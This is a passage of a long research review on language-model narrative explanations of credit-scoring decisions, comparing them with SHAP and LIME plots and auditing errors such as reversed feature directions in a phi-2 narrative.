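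A narrative from the paper's student dataset shows what they meant. The model had predicted that a student would fail mathematics, and GPT-4 wrote that the student's short journey to school and extra paid classes hinted at an effort to improve. Paying for classes may well be an effort, but living within 15 minutes of the school isn't, and a SHAP score for travel time doesn't measure motives. The lay critics complained instead that the narratives covered too few features to give a full account, which follows from the instruction to explain only the most important ones.

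### The credit survey

For the fourth survey, the researchers approached 75 people, of whom 68 finished it and passed an attention check. Each respondent played a bank employee reviewing a model's assessments of loan applicants from the German credit data. Respondents answered each of four questions twice, once from a plot and once from a narrative, and all eight cases were different.

| Question | Right with a narrative | Right with a SHAP plot | Difference |
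|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which one-sentence summary best describes why this person got a good or poor rating? | 83.8% | 33.8% | 50.0 points |
| 2. If two named features rose or fell, how would this probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% | 16.2 points |
| 3. Which statement corresponds to the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% | 5.9 points |
| 4. Which credit decision would you make? | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0 |

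Of the 68 participants, 57 answered question 1 correctly with a narrative and 23 with a plot, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The result for question 2 is less secure. Martens and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, but they tested only whether narratives did better. A test that allowed for a difference in either direction would give about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. On question 3, four more people answered correctly with a narrative than with a plot, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.237).

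The percentages for question 4 are the share of respondents who made the same decision as the model, not a measure of correctness, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no reason to expect agreement. The respondents' imaginary bank accepted only clients with high, above-average creditworthiness, so someone could fully understand why the model rated an applicant "good" and still refuse the loan. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested decisions against real outcomes outside credit, and narratives made no meaningful difference to accuracy there either.

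Respondents took about a minute per question. They were 10.6% slower on average with narratives, though the difference was not significant. Even so, 72.1% preferred narratives for speed.

Martens and colleagues argue that readers used the additional time well, because people who spent longer on a narrative gave more correct answers. The relationship is weak. They estimate that an extra minute is associated with about 3.6% more correct answers. The estimate for plots was almost identical (0.00061 per second, against 0.00059 for narratives) but too uncertain to be statistically significant. People who take longer may also be more careful, whichever format they are reading.

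### Why the first question favoured narratives

In question 1, respondents chose the best one-sentence summary of a decision. GPT-4 was instructed to end every narrative with a summary, so respondents could pick the option closest to the last lines they had read. Respondents who saw a plot had to compare the bars, decide which mattered and put the result into words themselves. The narratives' advantage shrank to 5.9 points on question 3, where respondents matched a statement to the explanation and a closing summary would have helped less.

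A summary that gives an applicant the two main reasons for a refusal is useful, but it doesn't require a narrative. A program could add "The main reasons were your overdrawn account and your lack of a job" to the end of a templated description, or print it under a plot.

The plots were probably also an easy format to beat. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, participants given a SHAP chart and a short note got 67.6% right on questions the chart could answer, twice the score for plots on question 1. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough. But a SHAP plot shows a contribution for every feature, and the datasets in the XAIstories paper have around 25 to 40 features, while the narratives covered only a few. Some of the benefit may have come from leaving features out, which a shorter plot could also do.

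A more basic weakness is that each question used a different applicant for each format. Suppose the applicant in the narrative for question 1 had one overwhelming problem, while the applicant in the plot had five of similar size. The first case would be easier to summarise in any format. Martens and colleagues do not describe giving half the respondents the plot and the other half the narrative for the same applicant, which would have removed the problem. The p-values account for the sampling of the 68 respondents but not of applicants, and each percentage in the table comes from a single applicant.

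Question 2 has a separate problem, because SHAP scores don't show what would happen if a feature changed. Xuan and colleagues marked only "cannot tell" as correct on such questions, whereas Martens and colleagues scored responses against one answer that they describe as based on the model's behaviour. Their respondents may have got it right by assuming that a feature's negative contribution meant its value should go up, as some of Xuan's interviewees did. That guess is often right in credit scoring, since more savings usually mean less risk, and common sense leads to the same answer. A higher score on question 2 could therefore reflect better understanding of the model or just more confident guessing.

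Nobody in the survey read a templated description, so the results can't support the case for narratives over descriptions. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) makes that case with the Antwerp benchmark. A narrative differs from a plot in at least four ways: it is in words, covers fewer features, ends with a summary and connects the features into a story. A templated description with a closing summary would share the first three. Comparing it with a narrative of the same decision would isolate the effect of the story.

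### The sample narrative with the wrong housing

The paper's sample credit narrative is about a 27-year-old unemployed man who applied for 750 Deutsche Marks for education. He had less than 100 Marks in savings and an overdrawn account, and the model predicted he should not get the loan. The researchers used GPT-4's first response rather than selecting one for quality.

This is the narrative, mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 wrote that a tenant lived in "their own house". GPT-4 also wrongly described savings of under 100 Marks as "significant" and wrote that the applicant "recently took" a loan of 750 Marks, when he had only applied for that loan and the model recommended refusing it. The published extract has eight sentences even with a passage cut out, so GPT-4 almost certainly exceeded the length limit too.

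Martens and colleagues describe their examples as understandable, natural and sufficiently detailed, and don't comment on the housing error. The error is easy to miss because the sentence reads well and the correct value is in a table of twenty features above the text.

How much the error matters depends on the reader. The applicant knows that he rents, so he would probably conclude that the lender had the wrong information about him, and might dispute a correct record. A bank employee who saw only the narrative would have no reason to doubt it. The survey couldn't detect either problem, because the respondents were reading about strangers and answered questions about the model's reasons. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, wrote in 2024 that the existing surveys covered users' preferences but not whether narratives were faithful.

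### Later comparisons of text with plots

Later studies mostly confirm that people prefer text to plots. In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) ran a pilot in which 20 participants each saw six predictions about students and house prices, both as bar charts and as narratives, and rated them from 1 to 5.

| What participants rated | Narrative | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the algorithm works | 4.44 | 4.07 |
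| Usefulness | 4.54 | 4.07 |
| Help in judging when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| Clarity | 4.55 | 3.57 |
| Level of detail | 4.17 | 2.99 |

Twelve participants preferred narratives overall and four preferred plots. The gap was widest for detail and narrowest for understanding how the algorithm works, so even by the participants' own account, narratives improved their comfort more than their understanding. The study did not test comprehension.

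The pilot also used the best narratives from an earlier round, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 90 each and the researchers scored them by hand. GPT-4's narratives averaged 1.79 out of 2 for correctness. Zytek and colleagues considered that too low for high-stakes decisions, where they wanted every narrative to score 2. A lender sending thousands of explanations could not pick the best by hand, so its applicants would get narratives closer to average quality.

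In *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025), non-experts compared LIME charts with explanations written by a language model. On a scale from confusing to clear, with zero in the middle, the charts averaged −0.30 and the written explanations 1.05. On a similar scale from complicated to easy, the averages were −0.28 and 1.10.

The largest recent study is *Can AI Help Explain AI?* by Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026). They showed 128 people charts from seven scenarios, with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Reported understanding improved in all seven scenarios, including one on credit risk. The gains were largest among people who had rarely used explanation tools, the group most like ordinary loan applicants.

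There are two reasons not to read this as a success for credit narratives in particular. The credit chart ranked the features that mattered to the model overall, so it didn't explain why any particular applicant was refused. And GPT-5.6 Sol's text was closer to a manual than a story, with headed sections on the type of chart, how to read it and what it implies.

Truss and colleagues had run the same survey in October 2025 with another 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, an older model. Perceived understanding rose by 0.43 points, slightly more than the 0.35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Martens and colleagues had expected better language models to improve on their results. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the results show no sign that a stronger model makes readers feel better informed.

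All of these measure how people feel about an explanation. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of charts explaining biased models, people who thought they understood a model better also tended to answer more questions about it correctly. But those who understood more also tended to trust the model slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), which is a sensible reaction to a biased model. So higher trust after reading a narrative doesn't show that the reader has understood it.

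### Tests with fixed sentences

Few studies have tested templated text with readers. The closest in credit are a small prototype study without a comparison group and a larger experiment with chatbots.

Chromik (2021), in *Making SHAP Rap*, built SHAPRap, an interface for private lenders on an invented crowd-lending platform. It displayed loan requests in a spreadsheet, with each cell coloured red or green according to how far it raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. Box plots showed how each feature value had contributed to past predictions. When users hovered over an element, they saw a short explanation generated from a template.

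Sixteen people with at least a graduate degree explored SHAPRap for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried to predict the model's output for six loan requests. Six participants did worse than random guessing. Eleven had said they understood at least which features were important, but only six of those eleven beat random guessing. The model used just seven features, far fewer than the German data contain.

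Some participants praised the wording of the templated text, and one thought that everyone would understand it, but they missed an overview. One suggested an executive summary for each loan request, and the XAIstories prompt ends with an instruction to write such a summary. This fits the idea that the summary accounted for much of the effect in the credit survey, although Chromik tested only one version and could not measure what the templates contributed.

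The chatbot experiment, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), had 306 participants, most of whom had no background in machine learning. They judged ten loan applications with advice from a model. One group got no explanations, and another got a dashboard with SHAP and four other explanation methods. Two groups used a chatbot that offered the same methods through buttons and pre-written messages. The last group could ask a GPT-4 chatbot anything, and it chose a method and explained the results in its own words.

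The GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the dashboard group and both button-chatbot groups at understanding which features mattered. It also took the longest, averaging 62 minutes against the dashboard group's 34, and relied more than the dashboard group on the model's advice when that advice was wrong. Yet the four groups with explanations did not differ significantly in how useful, clear, complete or coherent they found their explanations.

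This is the nearest thing to evidence that free-flowing text can leave lay people understanding a loan decision less well than fixed replies do, but the researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their pre-registered plan. They also measured understanding indirectly, by asking people which three features had most influenced their own decision and comparing these with the model's SHAP ranking. Someone could know what the model relied on and still choose to weigh other features. A conversation of several turns also differs from a single refusal letter.

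We have to look outside credit for a direct comparison of a chart, a template and a language model's text. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, explained the predictions of a model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and news articles by topic. The attribution scores belonged to individual words rather than to features such as income or debt. Ten participants with degrees in computational linguistics, most of them new to such explanations, saw the scores as a coloured heat map, a templated description or a text by GPT-3.5. They guessed the model's label and rated the explanation from 1 to 7. The researchers removed the label and close synonyms from GPT-3.5's texts so that the texts could not reveal the answer, a precaution that question 1 in the credit survey lacked.

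| | Heat map | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: label guessed correctly | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| News: label guessed correctly | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Film reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |
| Film reviews: helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| News: helpfulness | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.63 |

Participants found GPT-3.5's texts the easiest and most helpful on both tasks. With these texts, they guessed the model's label best on film reviews but worst on news, so higher ratings didn't consistently come with better understanding. The template was no easier to read than the heat map on news and only slightly easier on film reviews. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants found the templated texts quicker to read but wanted the associations and context that GPT-3.5's included. In *User Preferences for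 Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations* (2024), 25 AI researchers also preferred a language model's texts, which they found more detailed and pleasant to read.

GPT-3.5 added context but also introduced errors. In one film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It also interpreted the negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of its texts about reviews, partly because it confused a negative score, which is evidence against the predicted label, with a negative opinion of the film. Feldhus and colleagues designed their templates to rule out such mistakes, but they judged the templates too repetitive to satisfy lay readers on their own.

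## Language models given the scores, and language models left to guess them

The language models in the tests so far made mistakes even though their prompts contained the attribution scores. A narrative combines the ability to repeat a ranking of features that a program has computed with the ability to work out which features mattered. Geng and colleagues tested these abilities separately and found the models reliable only at repeating the ranking.

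Researchers trained two credit-scoring models, a logistic regression and XGBoost, on 39,239 LendingClub loans, about one in seven of which had defaulted. For each applicant, they ranked the 24 features by how much each contributed to the estimated risk. For XGBoost they used SHAP scores, and for the regression they multiplied each feature's coefficient by the applicant's value for that feature. They then gave 500 loans that neither model had trained on, half of them wrongly classified, to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

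### Copying a ranking

In the copying test, the prompt listed the 24 feature names in order of importance, with instructions to return them in the same order, in a fixed machine-readable format, without rearranging them based on credit knowledge. The test covered 500 loans, two credit-scoring models and three language models, and 2,999 of the 3,000 outputs were perfect. In the remaining output, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

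That is one wrong name in 72,000, but it would matter in a letter to an applicant. A missed payment in the last two months is more alarming than one 20 months ago, and an applicant who had paid on time all year would think the lender's records were wrong. The researchers caught the error by checking each name against the original list.

The near-perfect result doesn't show whether language models can report the direction of effects correctly or write accurate free prose. The outputs contained no signs, values or sentences, so the models could not describe a harmful feature as helpful or misstate an income. They only had to copy a list, which an ordinary program can do.

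The prompt also contained nothing that might conflict with the ranking. A narrative prompt usually does, because a language model needs the applicant's values to write a coherent account, as *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* points out, and it has expectations about what those values should mean. In one example from *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, the SHAP table showed that a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of success, but the language model wrote that it had lowered it. Geng and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which the prompt combines the applicant's values with a deliberately shuffled ranking, but they did not run it. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of credit narratives, notes that most proposals try to prevent errors by controlling what goes into the prompt. The copying test shows that this works for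 lists, but not whether it works for narratives.

### Guessing the top four

For the guessing test, Geng and colleagues removed the ranking. The prompt gave the applicant's 24 values and the predicted probability of default, and asked for the four features that had contributed most. They chose four because lenders usually give a refused applicant only a few main reasons. They scored each answer by its top-K overlap with the computed ranking:

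$$\text{Overlap@}K=\frac{|\hat T^{(K)}\cap T^{(K)}|}{K}$$

Here $T^{(K)}$ is the set of the $K$ most important features in the computed ranking, and $\hat T^{(K)}$ is the language model's set. An answer that names two of the true top four features scores 0.5, whatever their order.

Someone who picked four of the 24 names at random would also get some right. Each pick has a 4 in 24 chance of being in the true top four, so the average overlap would be 0.167. This is the figure to beat:

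| Credit-scoring model | Language model | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 |
| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 |
| Logistic regression | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| XGBoost | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.102 | 0.204 |
| Random picks | | 0.167 | 0.167 |

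Without examples, three of the six results are worse than chance, and the best is 0.233, or slightly less than one correct feature in four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed all four of the regression's top features for 381 of the 500 applicants, compared with about 228 expected from random picks. It kept choosing features that sound important in credit but that this regression ranked lower.

Including two worked examples in the prompt improved the guesses, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses for the logistic regression were still indistinguishable from chance. In the best case, GPT-4-turbo averaged about two correct features out of four, so a letter based on its answer would typically give two main reasons that were not among the credit model's top four. Only 21 of the 3,000 answers to prompts with examples named all four.

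The overlap rises automatically as the list gets longer, which can make poor guesses look good. When Geng and colleagues asked for a ranking of all 24 features, GPT-4-turbo without examples had an overlap of 0.827 with the regression's top 20, slightly below the 0.833 (20 in 24) that random picks would average. Gemini 2.5 Flash never returned a complete ranking. The other two models also put the features they got right in a poor order. None of their averages on Kendall's τ reached 0.4, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

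### Why general beliefs about credit are not enough

One applicant in the study rents a home in California, earns $30,000 and wants $2,000 for a holiday. The applicant uses 75.3% of their available revolving credit and has a FICO score of about 680. These data alone can't show which features contributed most to the model's risk estimate, because the attribution scores also depend on the credit-scoring model and, as the earlier worked example showed, on the reference group. Most people who know something about lending would point to the credit use and the modest income. They might be right, but two lenders' models could give this person the same risk for different reasons.

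Overlapping features make guessing harder still. LendingClub's data include a loan grade, a finer sub-grade and an interest rate, which carry much the same information about risk. A model can learn to rely mainly on any one of them, and general knowledge of credit isn't enough to predict which. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained LightGBM, another form of boosted trees, on a larger set of LendingClub loans. Sub-grade had almost five times the average importance of grade (0.062 against 0.013). The researchers also had three small language models estimate the chance of repayment for the same loans and computed SHAP scores for those estimates. All three relied more on grade than on sub-grade.

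LightGBM treated a higher interest rate as a sign that the borrower would repay, whereas all three language models treated it as a sign of risk. Higher rates do generally indicate more risk, but LightGBM probably had the opposite result because the sub-grade already accounted for most of the risk that the rate reflects. Anyone explaining LightGBM's decision from common sense would get the direction of this feature's effect wrong.

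Geng and colleagues tested three language models that are no longer the best available. A newer one might have more accurate general information about credit, but it would still lack the information that determines the scores. A language model that could run the credit-scoring model on altered applications could obtain that information, but it would then be computing an explanation instead of guessing one.

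An earlier, more optimistic study supports this reading. *In-Context Explainers* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) replaced feature names with letters such as A, B and C, so the language model could not rely on general beliefs about the features. The prompt contained 16 slightly altered versions of a case and the resulting changes in the output of the model being explained. GPT-4 identified important features about as well as LIME did with the same 16 alterations. But LIME with its usual 1,000 alterations was almost perfect on logistic regressions, so it remained the better choice.

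### Why examples helped more with logistic regression

Each example in Geng and colleagues' prompts gave a borrower's values and the correct top four features. The examples were the training loans with the highest and lowest predicted risk, which were unusual. For example, the borrower the regression rated safest had a recorded income of $6 million and wanted to borrow $5,000.

Geng and colleagues suggest that examples help language models more with logistic regression than with XGBoost because logistic regression weights each feature the same way for everyone. A feature with a large coefficient therefore tends to appear near the top for many applicants, and an example that shows this for one borrower is useful for the next. In XGBoost, a feature's effect varies with the other features, so examples from two borrowers are much less informative about a third. The results fit this explanation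 for two of the three language models. Examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's overlap by 0.351 on the regression and 0.088 on XGBoost, and GPT-4-turbo's by 0.316 and 0.169. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two gains were nearly equal.

The examples may have helped more by narrowing the choice of features than by showing how to choose among them. The two examples for the regression named seven different features in total, including income, loan amount and two versions of the FICO score. If an applicant's true top four all came from those seven, picking four of the seven at random would give an average overlap of 0.57, which is higher than GPT-4-turbo's 0.515. So even the best result doesn't show that the language model inferred how the regression scores a particular applicant.

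Kroeger and colleagues found that four examples with explanations were enough for GPT-4 to imitate standard explanation methods, but this result has a similar weakness. For the logistic regressions, they compared GPT-4's answers with the model's coefficients, which rank the features in the same order for every person, so GPT-4 could have done well by repeating the order in the examples.

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) found the same contrast between examples and computed scores in clinical data. It measured agreement on the important features as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Examples raised agreement only from 0.145 to 0.204, whereas putting another model's SHAP values in the prompt raised it to 0.658. The language model also made the predictions in this study. It repeated the SHAP values in its explanations, but its predictions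 hardly changed, and their accuracy improved by only 3 percentage points.

### When the language model makes the credit decision

A lender could also use a language model to score credit and ask it for its reasons. AlMarri and colleagues tested this with the three language models in their LendingClub study, none of which was trained on the loans. The best, Gemma-2-9B, had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for LightGBM.

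The researchers could still compute SHAP scores, because SHAP only needs to run a model repeatedly on altered inputs. This took about 440 runs per loan, so they limited it to 250 loans. They also asked each language model whether a given feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect on repayment. All three answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio had a negative effect, but Gemma-2-9B's SHAP scores showed that high ratios had raised its estimates of repayment. For sub-grade, the answers and the scores agreed.

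The same team measured the mismatch across more features in a follow-up. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, compared the stated direction of each numerical feature with the direction in the language model's SHAP scores. The loan data had 12 such features, and random answers would match on about four:

| Language model | Matches when asked for the direction only | Matches when also asked for a reason |
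|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

With so few features, random answers would match on seven or more features about 7% of the time, so only Gemma-2-9B was clearly better than chance. AlMarri and colleagues attribute the mismatches to associations with words in the feature names, such as "profit" or "liabilities". The wording of the question probably also contributed, because it named a feature without showing any applicant. The answers were therefore closer to general statements about credit than to reports of how the language model had reached an estimate.

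The four language models were also small. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports better results on other tasks for a range of language models, including stronger ones. It tested whether one model could predict another's answers more accurately after reading that model's explanations of itself. The explanations improved accuracy in every case, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So what a language model writes about its own decisions can contain real information. This doesn't help a lender that uses XGBoost, because a language model writing about XGBoost's decision has no decision of its own to describe.

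### Wording reasons and inventing them

The practical distinction for a lender is between using a language model to put computed reasons into words and using it to come up with the reasons, though the resulting texts can look identical. "Your high use of available credit raised your estimated risk" might restate the top row of an attribution list, or it might be a guess based on a credit-use figure of 75.3%. An applicant or loan officer who sees only the text can't tell which.

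*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale is not evidence of what caused a decision. It cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that experimenters had secretly switched.

In a test outside credit, a language model explained refusals more usefully when it was given the decision rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) used refusals that follow exact rules, such as eligibility for public housing, and concentrated on cases with several grounds for refusal. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision. With the rules in the prompt, 97% of the explanations by Gemma-4-31B passed. With only the application and the outcome, 58% passed, and for public housing the pass rate fell from 100% to 15%. Three smaller models given a complete, computed list of the reasons averaged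 95%. Arunkumar concludes that explanations of eligibility decisions should start from the function that made the decision.

To explain a credit-scoring decision, a lender first needs to compute the attribution scores if it doesn't already have them. It then gives the language model the features, directions and values to put into words, and checks the result. The lender can compute the scores even when the credit-scoring model is itself a language model, though this takes a few hundred extra runs per applicant.

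## A credit narrative that reversed the direction of the scores

Gregorius Pratama and Kuo-Kun Tseng built a credit-scoring system that follows this procedure up to the final check. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, they computed attribution scores, gave the most important ones to a small language model and compared one of its narratives with the scores. The narrative was fluent and correctly reported that the applicant was rated high risk. But it gave the wrong direction for three of the four features it named and omitted the feature that had raised the risk most.

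### The data and the credit-scoring model

The researchers used a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, 21.8% of which ended in default. Each application has eleven features, including age, income, home ownership, loan amount, loan purpose and a loan grade from A (safest) to G. Some entries are plainly wrong, such as an age of 144 and a job held for 123 years. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) uses this dataset as a stand-in for real credit records.

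Pratama and Tseng's credit-scoring model combines four boosted-tree models of different sizes and a neural network. A second, very small neural network takes their five estimates and returns the final probability of default. On 6,517 held-out test applications, the combined model had an AUC of 0.9539, compared with 0.9396 for the best single model, a random forest, and 0.8663 for a logistic regression.

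The gain over the random forest is statistically significant but has little effect on decisions. At the cut-offs the researchers chose, the combined model approved 364 borrowers who defaulted and refused 40 who repaid, while the random forest approved 370 and refused 44, a difference of ten errors in 6,517 decisions. The combined model is also harder to explain. The fast SHAP algorithm for trees doesn't work on a mixture of trees and neural networks, so the researchers approximated the SHAP scores by running the whole system repeatedly. They did this for 100 applicants, with a reference group of 200.

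### Adding LIME to SHAP

The researchers also computed scores with LIME. This method makes many altered copies of one applicant, runs the credit-scoring model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies that resemble the applicant count for more. The weights in the sum serve as the attribution scores:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the credit-scoring model, $g$ is the simple model, $z$ is an altered copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ weights that copy by how closely it resembles applicant $x$. $\Omega(g)$ penalises simple models that use many features. *Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring* (2020) states the assumption behind LIME, which is that a model behaves roughly like a weighted sum close to any one case, however complex it is overall.

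The earlier example of an applicant with high debt and a short credit history shows how LIME and SHAP can differ. The applicant's risk is 55%, but it would be 15% without the debt, 30% with a longer history and 10% with neither problem. If LIME gives these four cases equal weight and there is no penalty, the best-fitting sum assigns 30 points to debt and 15 to history, the same as SHAP. If it gives almost all the weight to the applicant and the two nearest cases, the scores approach 40 and 25, the drops in risk from fixing each problem alone. The LIME scores therefore depend on how the developer defines "close".

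LIME also draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) found that, on a boosted-tree credit model with badly chosen settings, repeated runs gave the same borrower completely different explanations. The effect was much smaller in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), where two runs on unchanged data produced rankings with a median correlation of 0.944 (1 means identical). Even there, rerunning LIME changed the ranking more than grouping people's ages into bands did. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME.

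Pratama and Tseng rescaled the SHAP and LIME scores to a common range and averaged them, hoping to cancel out the quirks of each method. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but agreed much less on the order. They put 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features in the same order, which could easily happen by chance with so few features. Only one feature was in the top three of both lists. LIME's most important feature was whether the applicant owned a home, which SHAP ranked eleventh. Some of the disagreement may come from the samples, since the researchers ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50.

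Averaging two rankings like these produces a third that neither method supports. Suppose a feature scores 1.0 in LIME and 0.1 in SHAP after rescaling. Its average of 0.55 puts it ahead of a feature that both methods score at 0.5. The combined scores also no longer add up to the difference between the baseline and the prediction, so a score of +0.33 doesn't mean a feature added 33 percentage points to the risk. The researchers suggest combining the two sets of top features instead, without averaging their positions.

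### What the list of four leaves out

The researchers passed only the four highest-scoring features to the language model. On average, those four accounted for 72.3% of an applicant's score mass (the sum of the scores' absolute values), so more than a quarter was missing from the model's input. For the typical applicant, it took six features to reach 80%.

Short lists are normal in this field. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* also uses four features, and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* uses three. Any format that shows only the top few features has the same gap, including a templated description or a shortened chart. A lender could partly close it by adding a line like "All other features together raised your estimated risk slightly". A program can compute that remainder by adding up the other features' SHAP scores, but the averaged scores have no meaningful total.

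The cut after the fourth feature can also be arbitrary. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of the same credit-card data. The strongest and weakest features kept their ranks, but the ranks of those in the middle varied considerably. A lender that retrained its model might therefore give an identical applicant a different fourth reason. The study recommends extra scrutiny of middle-ranked features before lenders use them in explanations to customers.

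Overlapping features cause a more serious loss. In the logistic regression, a previous default on the applicant's credit file was among the strongest signs of risk. In the combined model, it ranked 16th of 17 entries (the software splits home ownership and loan purpose into yes/no columns). The average size of its score was 0.0020, against 0.0768 for the loan grade. Pratama and Tseng explain that the grade already reflects the applicant's credit record, so the model can rely on the grade and make almost no use of the record itself.

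Someone whose old default led to a poor grade would then receive an explanation that mentions the grade but not the default. The explanation would be accurate about the model but of little use to the applicant. A grade is the lender's own rating, so "your loan grade raised your risk" comes close to saying that the lender considers the applicant risky because it rated them risky. If the default on file belonged to somebody else, the explanation would give the applicant no reason to look for the mistake.

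One solution is to explain the grade as a separate decision, naming the parts of the record that went into it. Another is to have SHAP fill in unknown features with values typical of people who share the known feature values, instead of the reference-group values that the researchers used. A previous default would then get some of the grade's score, because people with defaults tend to have worse grades, but features that the model doesn't use could also get scores.

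### The prompt to phi-2

The language model was phi-2, which Microsoft released in 2023. It has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is very small by current standards. Pratama and Tseng chose it because it could run on the same ordinary hardware as the credit-scoring model.

The prompt cast phi-2 as a credit risk officer and contained:

- the predicted probability of default and a risk band (high, moderate or low)
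- the applicant's data, one feature per line
- the four main drivers for this applicant, each with its score and the words "increases risk" or "decreases risk"
- the names of the five most important features across all applicants
- the names of the three features to which the model's output was most sensitive

The prompt was for two or three sentences that gave the risk level and key factors, compared the case with typical patterns and made a recommendation. The researchers set phi-2 to choose the most likely next word every time, so the same prompt always produces the same text.

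Two parts of this design make errors more likely. The last two lists in the prompt name features without giving directions, so phi-2 saw features described as important but not whether they helped or harmed this applicant. Income ranked third across all applicants and was the most sensitive input, so it should have appeared in both lists. The prompt also asked for a comparison with typical cases but supplied no data about them, so phi-2 could comply only by making something up.

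### The audited applicant

The applicant in the audit is 34, rents, earns $92,000 and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The loan has grade B and an interest rate of 13.5%, and there is no previous default on file. The combined model estimated the probability of default at 94%.

This is the worked example that comes with the researchers' code, and it can't be an ordinary record from the dataset. *Trends of defaulted loans based off of financial and lifestyle information*, a student project on the same data, reports that the largest loan is $35,000 and that no loan exceeds 83% of the borrower's income. The credit-scoring model was therefore extrapolating when it estimated the risk at 94%. Its decision trees split the data only at amounts that occurred in training, so they can't distinguish a loan of $92,000 from one of $35,000. The estimate may be reasonable for a loan equal to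 a year's income. Even if it isn't, the audit can test whether the text matches the scores.

Phi-2 wrote that the applicant's age, income and home ownership status made the risk high and that the venture purpose raised it further. The table compares these statements with the combined SHAP and LIME scores.

| Feature | Score | Effect according to the score | Effect according to phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
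| Loan amount | +0.3297 | Raises risk | Not mentioned |
| Rents a home | Positive | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Owns a home | Positive | Raises risk | Not mentioned |
| Venture purpose | −0.0720 | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.0569 | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.0092 | Lowers risk | Raises risk |

Three of the four statements that the researchers could check are wrong. The narrative omits the loan amount, whose score is almost three times the next largest, even though borrowing a full year's income is the obvious reason for concern. Age comes first in the narrative, although it was not among the four drivers in the prompt. Its score is close to zero, so it would not have belonged there even with the right direction.

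The rest of Phi-2's text is no better founded. It describes the venture purpose as "a unique factor that sets this case apart" and the applicant as similar to other high-risk cases, though the model had been shown no such cases. It also recommends monitoring the borrower's credit history, although the only item on defaults there was favourable.

An applicant who received this text would probably conclude that they should earn more or borrow for another purpose, and would have no reason to ask for a smaller loan. A loan officer might notice that $92,000 is a good income and distrust the explanation, but one with many applications to review could just as easily accept it, because the risk band is right and the reasons sound typical of credit decisions.

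### Why phi-2 got the directions wrong

Pratama and Tseng offer three explanations. One is that the system had no check on the output, which explains how the error got through but not why phi-2 made it.

Another is that the scores themselves have unstable signs, and the prompt didn't warn phi-2 of this. Income's score had its more common sign for only 53% of the 100 applicants, which the researchers compare to a coin flip. But this figure measures variation between applicants, and a perfectly dependable model would produce a similar one. If more income always meant less risk, applicants with above-average incomes would get negative scores and those with below-average incomes would get positive ones. With about half the applicants on each side, the more common sign would cover about half of them, and every score could still be correct.

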